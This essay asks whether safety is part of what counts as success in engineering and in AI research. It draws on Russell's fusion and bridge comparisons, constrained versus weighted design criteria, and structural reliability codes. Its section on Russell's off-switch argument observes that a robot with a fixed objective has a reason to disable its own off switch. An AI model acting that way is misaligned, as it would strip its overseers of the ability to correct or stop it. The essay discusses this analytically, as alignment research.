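# Safety as part of what counts as working: lessons from engineering for AI research

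## Where the question comes from

Every engineering field has a success criterion, a test for whether a product or result works, and fields differ in whether that test includes safety. A bridge that collapses under ordinary traffic has failed as a bridge, but a program with a security hole usually counts as working, and somebody repairs the hole afterwards. Safety is built-in when the success criterion includes it, as with bridges, and added when it comes from further work on a product that already counts as working, as with the program.

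Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which pattern their field follows and which it should follow. The best-known statement of the issue comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. He compared AI with nuclear fusion and bridge building, and argued that in both fields safety is simply part of the work.

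### The fusion and bridge comparisons

Russell made the fusion comparison in November 2014, in a reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay on the website Edge. Lanier, also a computer scientist, argued that talk of machines taking over is a kind of religion and that it distracts from where harm occurs. His example was a cheap drone that can kill. He argued that it makes no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm send out a swarm of them. In his view, the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to find a way to keep people from doing harm with it. If Lanier is right, most of the safety work falls to people who don't write the algorithms.

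Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", opens with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, in a passage reproduced on the discussion forum LessWrong. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford dismissed the hope of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that an expert's assurance that something is impossible can become outdated within hours, though he granted that this does not prove AI will end the world. He proposed that AI researchers change their aim and treat value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objectives match what people actually want, as an "intrinsic part" of AI, much as containment is part of fusion research.

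Fusion researchers have to hold very hot fuel together long enough for it to react. A physicist who works on that problem is doing fusion research, and nobody would file the work under a separate heading. (Russell's word was containment. Fusion physicists call the holding of the fuel confinement, and keep the other word for the barriers that hold radioactive material in.)

Russell returned to nuclear energy several times, but his example changed. In slides that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps online, he asked whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment. By *Human Compatible* (2019), he had switched to fission, the splitting of atoms that drives existing nuclear power stations. He wrote that someone who discusses containment failure in such plants is asking for more work on containment and has no wish to ban nuclear physics. In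 a New York Times article, Russell (2019) described a nuclear explosion as nuclear power in an uncontrolled form. These comparisons are not interchangeable, because a fusion device that cannot hold its fuel produces no useful power, whereas a fission plant with weak containment can sell electricity for years before anything goes wrong.

The origin of the bridge remark is less certain. Its wording comes from Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, who quoted it to Russell in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). In Pinker's version, no one "talks about building bridges that don't fall down ..." Pinker credited an interview that he did not name, and he used the remark to argue against Russell's warnings. Russell did not dispute the wording in his reply. The slides for Russell's talk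 *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) contain a similar line: "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI."

In the same conversation with Pinker, Russell described how engineers reach that point. If someone proposes a reactor with molten sodium in its pipes, nuclear engineers ask what would happen if the sodium met the water on the turbine side, and if it would cause an explosion, they change the design. A leak that lets the two liquids meet is a hazard, meaning a state of a system that can lead to harm. It is a hazard even if nobody gets hurt. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a single hazard can carry several risks. A leak might be fairly likely to ruin a pump, for example, and very unlikely to breach the reactor building. Engineers can reduce the risk by making leaks rarer or strengthening the building, but to remove the hazard they would need a coolant that does not react with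 water.

### What AI researchers count as success

The comparisons rest on a complaint about the definition of success that AI inherited. Russell told Pinker that economists, statisticians and control engineers all take the objective as given and ask only how well a decision or a device achieves it. AI researchers did the same, and Russell accepts some of the blame, since he wrote the first three editions of the textbook that way. His 2019 slides define a machine as intelligent, in the old sense, to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve *its* objectives, and as beneficial, in the sense he prefers, to the extent that they are likely to achieve *ours*. A machine that flawlessly pursues a badly written objective therefore succeeds under the old definition but fails under the new one.

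Russell's slides give a small example of how a measure of success can leave out harm. Designers train a program that classifies photographs to minimise a loss, a number that expresses how bad its mistakes are. To calculate the loss, they need a loss matrix, a table that sets a penalty for each way of confusing one thing with another. Typically they give every mistake the same penalty. If each penalty is 1, the average loss is the share of photographs that the program gets wrong. Two programs that each mislabel five photographs in a hundred therefore receive the same score, even if one confuses breeds of dog and the other's errors include labelling a person as a gorilla. Russell cites this last error in his slides, along with the millions spent on repairing the public relations disaster that followed. He proposed that the program instead treat the penalties as uncertain, answer "don't know"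 where a mistake might be serious, and ask people for guidance.

AI researchers use "capability" to mean what a system can do, as distinct from whether it does it safely. They compare capabilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 interview with Russell, describes a well-known example, Google DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari video games better than people within hours. The program received only the picture on the screen and the goal of raising the score. A game score doesn't measure harm to people. This doesn't matter while the program can act only inside the game, but it becomes a problem when researchers use the same kind of scoring for systems that act in the world.

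*Human Compatible* argues that designers can write the missing concerns into the objective for a self-driving car, but not for machines far more capable than people. A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible would, if it took the order literally, drive at 180 miles per hour. If it were also told to respect the speed limit, it would accelerate and brake as hard as it could and swerve through the traffic. With enough further conditions, it would drive roughly as a skilled person does. Russell thinks this approach can work for cars because many of the failures turn up in simulators or during millions of miles of supervised testing. More capable machines could affect the whole world, and he argues that their designers would have no simulator and no second attempt. His technical reason is that a powerful optimiser will often push whatever its designers left out of the objective to an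 extreme value if doing so gains a little on the things they put in.

That argument is strongest for machines that did not exist when he made it. The photograph example does not depend on superintelligence, and it is better evidence that a field can overlook harm because of how it measures success.

### The open letter and "make safe AI"

In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter on the direction of AI research and was the first to sign it. According to Quanta Magazine, thousands of others signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. They recommended more research into making increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and wrote, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." By the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for grants funded by the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the 37th signatory.

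Research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems is now called AI safety, and the letter helped to give it standing. But the signatories asked for less than Russell had on Edge two months earlier. A field can expand its safety research as an addition, with separate grants and specialists, while everyone else still judges systems by capability alone. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015), published that June, quotes a lecture announcement in which Russell argued that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required".

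His later formula, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*, is the title of a London Futurists podcast episode that appeared after the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Making AI safe means taking a system built to some other standard and trying to limit the harm it does, whereas making safe AI means starting from a design that yields safe behaviour by itself.

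Russell had a particular design in mind. In his 2019 slides he gives the machine a single objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The off switch shows why the uncertainty matters. Let U be the value to a person of some action that a robot could take, with U below zero if the action would do harm. The robot does not know U. It can act at once, which is worth U on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait and let the person decide. A person who knows what she wants will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when it is negative, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0:

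E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 5, because the person will block the action if it is bad. The robot therefore does better by its own objective if it leaves the switch alone. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and one with a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch, since it cannot achieve that objective once it is off.

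The result assumes a person who knows her own preferences and acts on them, but the same slides describe real people as irrational, inconsistent and sometimes nasty. Russell also conceded to Pinker that such a machine might change the preferences it is meant to serve, and that nobody knows which changes would be acceptable. So in 2020 "make safe AI" was still a research programme with hard problems to solve, whereas the engineers in the bridge remark already know how to build a bridge that stands.

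### How developers train a language model

The formula is harder to apply to language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots. They are a product of machine learning, in which, as Russell told CNN (2023), systems learn through their own experience to get better at achieving objectives. Developers build language models in stages.

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and feed it enormous amounts of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, so the loss is high for a confident wrong guess and close to zero for a confident right one. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the loss. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. The loss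 does not distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so unless the developers have removed harmful text beforehand, a correct guess in a recipe for poison is scored the same way as one in a recipe for bread.

At this point the model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. They also have people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that a computer has confirmed are correct. During this training they usually also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and before release they may add filters that block some of what still gets through.

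The order of the steps cannot settle whether safety was added to a working model or was part of making it work. The adjustment comes second, so it looks like added safety. But hardly anyone would sell the unadjusted model as a chatbot, and a developer could fairly reply that the adjusted model is the first version that works at all. Answering the question requires knowing what test developers use to decide that they have succeeded, and whether a dangerous model would fail it.

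Accounts differ on how far Russell has persuaded his colleagues. In 2020 he told Pinker that a former president of AAAI, the main professional association for AI researchers, had written to him to say that everyone had thought he was "nuts" five years earlier, but that he had been right. According to a profile in Air Mail, "no one much listened". Both accounts can be true if researchers came to accept that the danger is real but kept measuring success as before.

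The comparisons leave three questions open. The first is what separates built-in from added safety, since the timing of the work does not. The second is what made safety part of bridge builders' idea of a bridge. Bridges used to fall down much more often than they do now, so something changed, and Russell's remark does not explain what. The third is whether the same causes exist, or could exist, in AI, and whether AI researchers would be right to copy the result.

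## What it means for safety to be part of a success criterion

How people choose between designs, not when they do the safety work, shows whether safety is built in or added. A design x has performance f(x) and risk g(x), such as the probability that it fails dangerously within a year. Performance and risk can be related in four ways, and the same design can be chosen or rejected depending on which one applies.

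### Four arrangements

In the strictest arrangement, safety is a condition of success, a limit that a design must meet before its performance counts at all. If c is the highest risk people will accept, they

maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c

They discard every design above the limit and take the best performer among the rest.

A weighted score has no limit. People subtract risk from performance at an exchange rate, λ (the Greek letter lambda), and

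maximise f(x) − λg(x)

A high λ makes risk expensive, but a design can always pay for more risk with more performance.

Safety can also be a separate later test. People look for the best performer first, and somebody else, usually with other measures, then checks the risk:

maximise f(x), then test g(x)

Safety and function are coupled when, because of how a thing works, the same physical event ends both. When a dike bursts, it stops holding back the sea and immediately endangers the people behind it. Even a landowner who cares only about his crops therefore has a reason to keep the dike from bursting.

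Suppose a company can build one of three machines, and the highest acceptable probability of a dangerous failure is 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Design | Performance | Yearly probability of failure | Within the limit? | Score if λ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 in 100 | No | 80 |
| B | 90 | 1 in 1,000 | No | 88 |
| C | 70 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | 69.98 |

The condition selects C because it rules out the other two machines. The weighted score, with a weight of 2,000, selects B, which has ten times the acceptable risk, even though that weight penalizes a failure that is certain to happen by twenty times the performance of the best machine. Any weight below about 1,100 selects A, and only a weight above about 20,200 selects C.

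If the company looks at performance first, it selects A and then finds that the risk is a hundred times too high. Its engineers add a protective device that cuts the risk tenfold, but the machine still fails once in 1,000 years on average, which misses the limit.

The company could instead have dropped A, tested B, dropped that too and arrived at C. Testing designs in order of performance until one passes always gives the same result as the condition. A later test is therefore weak only when people don't return to the list after a design fails, and they often don't, because they have already spent their money on A. Repairing A can also be the better choice. If a better device cut A's risk a hundredfold but lowered its score from 100 to 80, A would meet the limit and still beat C.

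In this example, coupling is not enough to make the company choose C, the only machine within the limit. Suppose a dangerous failure also wipes out the machine's performance for that year. The company can then expect 99 points a year from A, 89.9 from B and just under 70 from C, so it still builds A. If a failure instead destroys the machine for good and the company plans for fifty years of service, it builds B, which has an expected total of about 4,390 points, against 3,910 for A and 3,500 for C. Coupling gives the company a reason to avoid failures, but that reason is only as strong as the value of the lost output, which may be small compared with the harm to people nearby.

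Engineers can also design a system to stop functioning when it becomes dangerous. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of the dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver falls asleep. Someone had to think of that danger and fit the handle, whereas a breach in a dike ends the protection without anyone arranging it.

Safety is most clearly built in when a design must be safe to count as successful. Including safety as a weighted term in a score also builds it in, but if the weight λ is low enough, safety has almost no effect on the result. Testing for safety later usually means that safety is added on, though the test works as a condition of success if failing it can really send a design back.

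### When a weight can replace a limit

A limit of 1 in 10,000 and a weight of 20,500 both select C. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) examines when the choice between a limit and a weight is a matter of taste. It discusses neural networks that have to meet a fixed requirement, such as a safety level or a memory budget, and the common practice of turning that requirement into a penalty with a fixed weight.

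They prove that under standard conditions a suitable weight exists if the problem is convex, which roughly means that each further cut in risk requires giving up more performance than the last. The three machines fit this pattern, since going from A to B gives up 10 points for a large drop in risk, and going from B to C gives up 20 points for a much smaller one. But to find the right weight, the company has to know how performance and risk trade off near the limit, which is most of what it was trying to find out.

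In other problems, no weight makes the weighted score select the same machine as the condition. Suppose B scores 72 instead of 90, and the limit is now 1 in 1,000. B just meets the limit and beats C by two points, so the condition selects it. For B to have a higher weighted score than A, λ has to be above about 3,100. For B to have a higher weighted score than C, λ has to be below about 2,020. No λ meets both requirements, so B is never selected. As λ increases, the selection changes from A, the most dangerous machine, directly to C.

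Ramirez and colleagues show the same failure with a continuous choice. Let x lie anywhere between 0 and π/2, let cos x be the loss to minimise, and require that sin x be at most 0.5. The best permitted choice is x ≈ 0.52, where sin x is exactly 0.5. If we replace the limit with a penalty of weight λ, we minimise cos x + λ sin x instead. On this range the curve bulges upwards whatever the weight, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends and never at 0.52. With λ below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. With λ above 1 it is at 0, which is needlessly cautious because sin x is zero but the loss is as large as it can be.

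They also trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. An alternative method, which raises the weight during training while the requirement is unmet and lowers it when the requirement is exceeded, reached the target with 15 of 20 settings. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked. So this experiment shows that a good weight can be hard to find, while the cosine example shows that one may not exist.

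Even if the weight is correct, a weighted score can switch from a safe option to a dangerous one when the dangerous option's performance improves. Suppose the company uses λ = 20,500, and its engineers then improve A until it performs at 300, with the same risk as before. A now scores 95 and beats C, which scores 69.8. A limit on risk would still exclude A, however well it performed.

People can also lower a weight without attracting attention. As Ramirez and colleagues argue, outsiders can check a stated limit, and anyone who raises it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement just as surely, but it looks like routine tuning. A language model that must never give an unsafe answer might end up giving a few in return for a little more helpfulness, without the developers ever recording that they had agreed to this.

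A limit isn't right for every purpose. The same researchers recommend penalties for soft preferences, and warn that a hard limit may impose a stricter cutoff than the problem warrants. A machine with a yearly risk of 1.1 in 10,000 and a score of 99 would lose to C, though many people would prefer it. Below the limit, extra safety earns no credit. And a network that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data, whichever method its developers used.

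Performance can itself have several parts, such as speed, cost and noise, and combining them is a further problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Maarten Franssen, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argued in 2005 that combining design criteria has the same structure as combining votes, because each criterion ranks the designs as a voter ranks candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1950 that no general method of combining such rankings meets a short list of reasonable demands, and later versions of the theorem cover some cases in which designs are scored numerically. If Franssen is right, engineers usually cannot show rigorously that a design is the best overall, and they have to decide how much one criterion is worth in terms of another. A safety limit removes safety from these trade-offs, but somebody still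 has to choose the limit.

### Whether "working" already means "safe"

If safety is already part of what a word like "bridge" or "works" means, perhaps none of this is necessary. Philosophers of engineering have examined that possibility, and they distinguish internal values from external ones. Engineers see internal values, such as efficiency and reliability, as part of good engineering whatever the product is for. External values, such as health and sustainability, concern the effects of technology on life outside engineering.

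Safety started out as an external value, but most branches of engineering have incorporated it into their technical codes, standards and methods of calculation. A value can also be only partly incorporated. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires members to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount, but only encourages sustainable development. In the terms used above, the code makes safety a condition and sustainability something to be weighed.

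Van de Poel and Kroes (2006), in *Technology and Normativity*, ask whether the claim that a machine is malfunctioning rests on moral norms or on practical rationality, the norms for choosing means to one's ends. The answer matters because, if malfunction were a moral idea, a machine that endangered people would be malfunctioning by definition.

In *The normativity of artefacts*, Franssen argues that calling an artefact good or malfunctioning is a judgment about practical rationality. In his analysis, a good drill has features that give anyone who wants a hole drilled a reason to use it, provided that the person knows how and the circumstances are right, while a malfunctioning drill has features that give a person a reason not to use it for drilling. These reasons depend on what the user is trying to achieve. Franssen accepts that makers and users have a moral duty not to put others at risk,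 but he finds no general link between that duty and malfunction. A broken tool is not necessarily more dangerous to bystanders than a working one, and killing one's neighbour is wrong regardless of the quality of the knife.

The ordinary idea of a working product therefore seems to cover harm to users better than harm to other people. A drill that gives its user electric shocks is a poor drill, because the user has an obvious reason to stop using it. If a drill works perfectly but slowly poisons the people next door, its user has no such reason unless he cares about them or somebody makes him pay for the damage. A field that relies on users to notice what is wrong with its products will therefore tend to miss harm to third parties.

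Other philosophers tie morality more closely to the object. In *Technical Artefacts*, Kroes argues that artefacts have inherent moral significance because they combine physical features with the purposes people intend for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the more modest claim that an object counts as a knife only if one can cut with it "in an acceptable way". The word "acceptable" leaves room for safety but doesn't settle who must find the knife acceptable, and a cook may be content with one that a factory inspector would ban.

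Engineers' usage supports Franssen's view that what kind of thing an object is depends on its design. He points out that many early jet engines exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition, and engineers still called them jet engines. So a product's name is little evidence of whether its makers treat safety as part of success.

### What a single number for risk leaves out

The formulas treat g(x) as known, but in practice people have to estimate it. Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, starts one step earlier and asks what a design should be safe *against*. If a bridge collapses, people hold the engineers who designed it responsible. But people also fall from bridges while climbing the arches, drop things on the boats below, commit crimes in the dark corners underneath and jump off to kill themselves. Engineers have not traditionally regarded most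 of these as their problem. So even in bridge building, safety against collapse is built in, while safety against much else is largely added, through fences and lighting. Russell's comparison is about collapse, and it would be weaker if it covered everything that can go wrong on a bridge.

Hansson also denies that a low calculated risk is enough to make a design safe. He distinguishes risk in the narrow sense, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't, or can't even list what might happen. Engineers rarely know how people will behave around a new machine. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have sometimes driven faster or braked later. Several common safety practices make sense only as protection against this uncertainty. Engineers replace a flammable material with a fireproof one, even where they could have kept the flammable one cool. They also put several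 independent barriers in a row, so that if one fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the next may hold.

Hansson's main example is a ship whose calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. On those figures, the money would do more good elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and no calculation can reliably estimate the chance that it is itself mistaken.

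The same doubt applies to machine C. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that the engineers have overlooked something that makes C as dangerous as A. The overall probability of failure then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000, and C no longer meets the limit. Most of that risk comes from the possible oversight rather than the failures the engineers calculated. In practice, nobody could estimate the chance of such an oversight. A limit on calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation, which is a strong reason to demand a margin as well.

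Hansson's argument has a problem that he doesn't dwell on. If the possibility of error justifies a precaution whatever its drawbacks, it justifies every precaution, and no ship would sail. Lifeboats are a persuasive example because they are familiar, they help regardless of why a ship is sinking, and a ship can carry them and still do its job.

### Pinker, Russell and the word "intelligence"

In their June 2020 conversation for the Future of Life Institute, Pinker and Russell disagreed about whether AI needs any of this. Pinker argued that the well-known stories of AI catastrophe are self-refuting. They assume that designers would give a machine one goal and control over the planet without testing it, and that a machine supposedly brilliant enough to cure cancer would do so by giving people tumours to experiment on. He pointed out that even carmakers don't design only for getting from A to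 B, since they also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He then quoted the bridge remark and concluded that AI which avoids such idiocies "is just AI". In his view, avoiding them is what intelligence consists of, so there is nothing to add.

Russell replied that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. That definition rules out the problem without solving it: "The question is, how do we create any such thing?" Researchers only had methods for building machines that pursue whatever objective their designers specify.

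He also rejected the point about cars. A machine with many goals still has, in effect, a single ranking of possible futures, and its designers would have to be sure the ranking accounted for everything people care about. Russell's example of an omission was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it among human values, because nobody is debating whether to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes.

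If designers forget a harm, it has a weight of zero in their score, and in the example of the three machines, a score with that weight selects A. Russell made this argument about objectives, but it also applies to limits, because designers can't set a limit on a harm they haven't thought of. Making safety a condition of success therefore protects people only from the dangers a field has recognised. For other dangers, engineers need something like Hansson's barriers or, as Russell proposes, a machine designed to treat its objective as incomplete.

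Pinker fell back on testing, saying that engineers should test a system very thoroughly before giving it control over anything. Russell doubted that tests would be enough. Intel had tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault, and a test of a very capable machine would have to cover all the ways it could use the world to reach its goal. Russell was arguing against relying on testing alone, and did not suggest testing less.

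The best evidence in the conversation concerned an ordinary product, Facebook. Russell described an exchange there with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who worked for the company. LeCun had written that there was no real risk, since only a very foolish designer would give a powerful system the wrong goal and release it worldwide. Russell asked whether optimising click-through, the rate at which users click on what the system shows them, was an example. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. When Russell asked why, LeCun said it had been the wrong objective.

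The story comes from one side of a dispute, and it gives Pinker some support because the company corrected its mistake. But by the company's own measure, the system had been working all along. Intelligent people had built it and run it on an enormous number of users before they decided that the measure was wrong. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers.

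Pinker's claim was about the meaning of a word and Russell's was about what people in a field do, so they were partly addressing different questions, and both could be right. We can define "bridge" to exclude any structure that collapses under ordinary traffic, but the definition would not make any structure stronger. Conversely, engineers will call a prototype a jet engine even if it explodes, but no airline will buy it. The bridge remark is about how engineers talk. They could leave safety unmentioned because every calculation already includes it, or because it has never occurred to them.

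### How to tell where a field stands

Better evidence comes from what people in a field accept, pay for and throw away. One can ask whether they say that a product that performs superbly but is too dangerous has failed, or that it works but has a safety problem. If they reject it, would still better performance change their minds? When a product fails a safety check, do they return to other designs, or do they repair it and release it regardless of the result? If nobody had checked, would the danger have shown up anyway as a loss of function?

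A condemned bridge that still stands is a useful example because it is unsafe but can still carry traffic. A collapse would end safety and function together, so it could not show which of them mattered to the engineers. Suppose inspectors find corrosion in the girders of a road bridge, and engineers calculate that it no longer has the required strength. The council closes it, although it carried its traffic yesterday and would very probably do so tomorrow. No physical event has ended the bridge's function, so a coupling between safety and function cannot explain the closure. Heavy use is no reason to keep the bridge open, since more traffic strengthens the case for closing it. The engineers are applying a condition of success, which they would state in terms of limit states, the boundaries beyond which a structure no longer meets a stated requirement.

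The council might reopen the bridge to cars but not lorries. This would keep the safety standard unchanged and reduce the load enough for the bridge to meet it. If the council instead kept the bridge open to all traffic because the detour was long, it would be trading safety against convenience. In practice, it would be treating safety as one factor in a weighted score, even if its regulations required the bridge to meet the standard.

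Safety can be a condition of success even for a racing car, whose designers want speed and would happily give up comfort, economy and a long service life to get it. Suppose the rules of the race require every car to pass a crash test. A car that fails cannot start, even if it is two seconds a lap faster. This condition can work even if the designers regard safety as a nuisance and do no more than the rules require. That is why the tests for whether safety is part of a success criterion are based on what people accept, not on their motives.

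The racing car also shows that making safety a condition of success does not by itself make a product safe. Racing a car that has passed inspection is still far more dangerous than driving to work, but the driver has agreed to that risk and the organisers have set their limit accordingly. The same car would fail on a public road, because it would endanger other people who have not agreed to that risk. Safety can therefore be part of the success criterion in two fields that tolerate very different amounts of risk.

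A fixed limit on harm fits chemotherapy least well. Many of the drugs kill cells that divide quickly, whether cancerous or healthy. Nausea, hair loss and a higher risk of infection are common, and some patients die of the treatment. If doctors held every medicine to the limit they would set for a headache pill, they would have to reject most of these drugs. They accept them because untreated cancer is often worse, and they would accept more severe side effects from a drug that cured more people. In medicine, this judgment of a drug's good and bad effects together, for a stated use, is called the benefit-risk balance.

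Safety is still part of what counts as success for a cancer drug, because a drug that did more harm than good would have failed as a medicine, however many tumours it shrank. Weighing its harms against its benefits is unusually easy to defend, because the patient who bears the harm also stands to gain. Doctors also set limits, reducing the dose or stopping treatment when the damage to a patient's blood or heart becomes too great, even if the tumour is still shrinking.

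## Structural engineering: the safety margin as part of the design calculation

Engineers design a new bridge using essentially the same calculation that leads a council to close a corroded one. They estimate the load each part will carry and the strength it will have, and check that the strength exceeds the load by a required margin. The same check shows that a beam can do its job and that it is safe. A second engineer may review the figures, but there is no separate safety calculation.

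The two calculations coincide because most structures exist to hold things up. Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos and two colleagues made this point in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 report published by the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory. They wrote that the main functional requirement of the parts of a building or bridge is generally "to support loads safely". Their exception was a water tank, whose main requirement is not to leak. Its designer may deal with leaks first and then check whether the tank is strong enough, but the design isn't finished until the tank passes that check.

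### From safety factors to limit states

Until the 1960s, engineers expressed the whole margin as one number, the factor of safety. Ellingwood describes the method in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards). Designers calculated the stress in each part and kept it below the material's strength divided by the factor. For example, they might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60% of the level at which steel starts to stretch permanently, which gives a factor of 5/3. Nobody knew how likely such a beam was to fail, because the standard's writers had chosen the factor by judgment, from experience.

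A single factor can be badly misleading when two loads work against each other. In an example from the 1980 report, a structure's weight squeezes its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch while the wind pulls on it with a stress of 500, leaving a net pull of 100. If the material can withstand a pull of 200, the factor of safety appears to be 2. But if the wind load is only 20% higher than expected, the wind's pull rises to 600, the net pull doubles to 200, and the margin is gone. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England in 1965.

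Engineers therefore began to list a structure's limit states and to check each one. According to the 1980 report, a structure reaches a limit state when it "becomes unfit for its intended purpose". Ultimate limit states include collapse, buckling and overturning. Serviceability limit states include sagging, cracking and vibration that make a building unpleasant or hard to use. Designers may accept a higher probability of reaching a serviceability limit state, because doing so endangers fewer lives.

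Under this definition, a floor fails if it collapses or if it bounces too much. The main European design standard similarly defines a structure's reliability as its ability to fulfil its specified requirements, which covers safety, serviceability and durability together, according to *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, a report from the European Commission's research centre.

Modern codes replace the single factor with several. In the United States, a basic check for a floor beam is

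φRₙ ≥ 1.2D + 1.6L

Here Rₙ is the beam's nominal strength, D is the effect of the building's permanent weight, and L is the effect of people, furniture and other changing loads. The factor φ is below 1 to allow for a beam that turns out weaker than it should be. L has a larger factor than D because engineers can predict the weight of a concrete slab much better than the weight of the people and furniture on it.

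Suppose D is 50, L is 40 and φ is 0.9. The right-hand side comes to 124, so the beam needs a nominal strength of at least 138. A beam with a strength of 130 could carry the expected load of 90, but it fails the check. The designer has to pick another beam, no matter how much money the weaker one would have saved. Passing the check is therefore a condition of success in the sense defined earlier.

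### The reliability index

To choose the factors, code committees need some measure of how safe a design is. They treat the resistance R and the load S as uncertain quantities and say that the structure fails if R is less than S. Each quantity has a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how far it typically strays from the mean. If R and S are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the difference R − S is also normal, and the reliability index is

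β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, the point of failure. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a beam's mean strength is 150 and the mean load is 90, with standard deviations of 15 and 12. The average margin is 60 and its standard deviation is √(225 + 144), or about 19.2. The index is therefore 60/19.2, or about 3.1, and the probability of failure is about 9 in 10,000.

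Suppose the load is less predictable, with a standard deviation of 25, and everything else stays the same. The margin's standard deviation rises to about 29.2, the index falls to about 2.1, and the probability of failure rises to about 0.02. The beam is more than twenty times as likely to fail, although the ratio of mean strength to mean load is still 5/3. To bring the index back to 3.1, the designer would have to raise the beam's mean strength to about 181, if its standard deviation stayed at 15.

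Snow has much the same effect on real roofs. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) compares Minneapolis, where snow falls reliably every winter, with Baltimore, where it usually melts between storms but occasionally piles up fast. The largest loads on record in the two cities are very similar. Under the old method, engineers took the load expected at a site about once in 50 years and multiplied it by 1.6 everywhere. That gave too small a margin in places like Baltimore, where an extreme winter is much worse than a typical one. The 2022 edition of the American loading standard raised Baltimore's design load on the ground from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot. For two sample metal buildings, the change added about 1% to the total cost.

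The formula is simpler than the methods committees use. Extreme winds, for example, do not follow a normal distribution, so Ellingwood and his colleagues replaced non-normal distributions with normal ones that match them near the point of failure. They also warned that engineers seldom know the true distributions. They called a probability calculated without that knowledge "notional" and recommended using it only to compare designs.

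### How American engineers chose the target

Even with a formula for reliability, engineers must decide how reliable a building should be. Ellingwood recalls that the question became urgent after a series of disasters, including Hurricane Camille in 1969, the San Fernando earthquake in California in 1971 and the collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena's snow-covered roof in 1978. Investigators found weaknesses in the existing codes. In the summer of 1979, Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell joined Ellingwood at the Bureau to work out a common set of load factors for steel, concrete, timber and masonry.

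Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues started from existing designs rather than from the number of deaths society would tolerate. They calculated the reliability index for beams, columns, walls and other parts that just met the standards then in force. The results ranged from about 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls. Many common parts fell between 2.5 and 3, and engineers broadly agreed that those designs were satisfactory. The group therefore set targets of 3.0 for weight combined with occupancy or snow, 2.5 where wind was involved and 1.75 for earthquakes. They then looked for load factors that would bring the widest range of designs close to those targets. *Probability Based Load Criteria* (1982) presented this procedure, which engineers call calibration, to the profession.

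The group's calculations favoured a factor of about 1.1 for permanent weight, but they doubted that engineers would accept such a low number and settled on 1.2. They also noticed that buildings seemed less reliable against wind and earthquakes than against gravity. They could not tell whether the difference was real, because walls and neighbouring parts may share a load in ways the calculation misses, so they left the question for the profession to debate.

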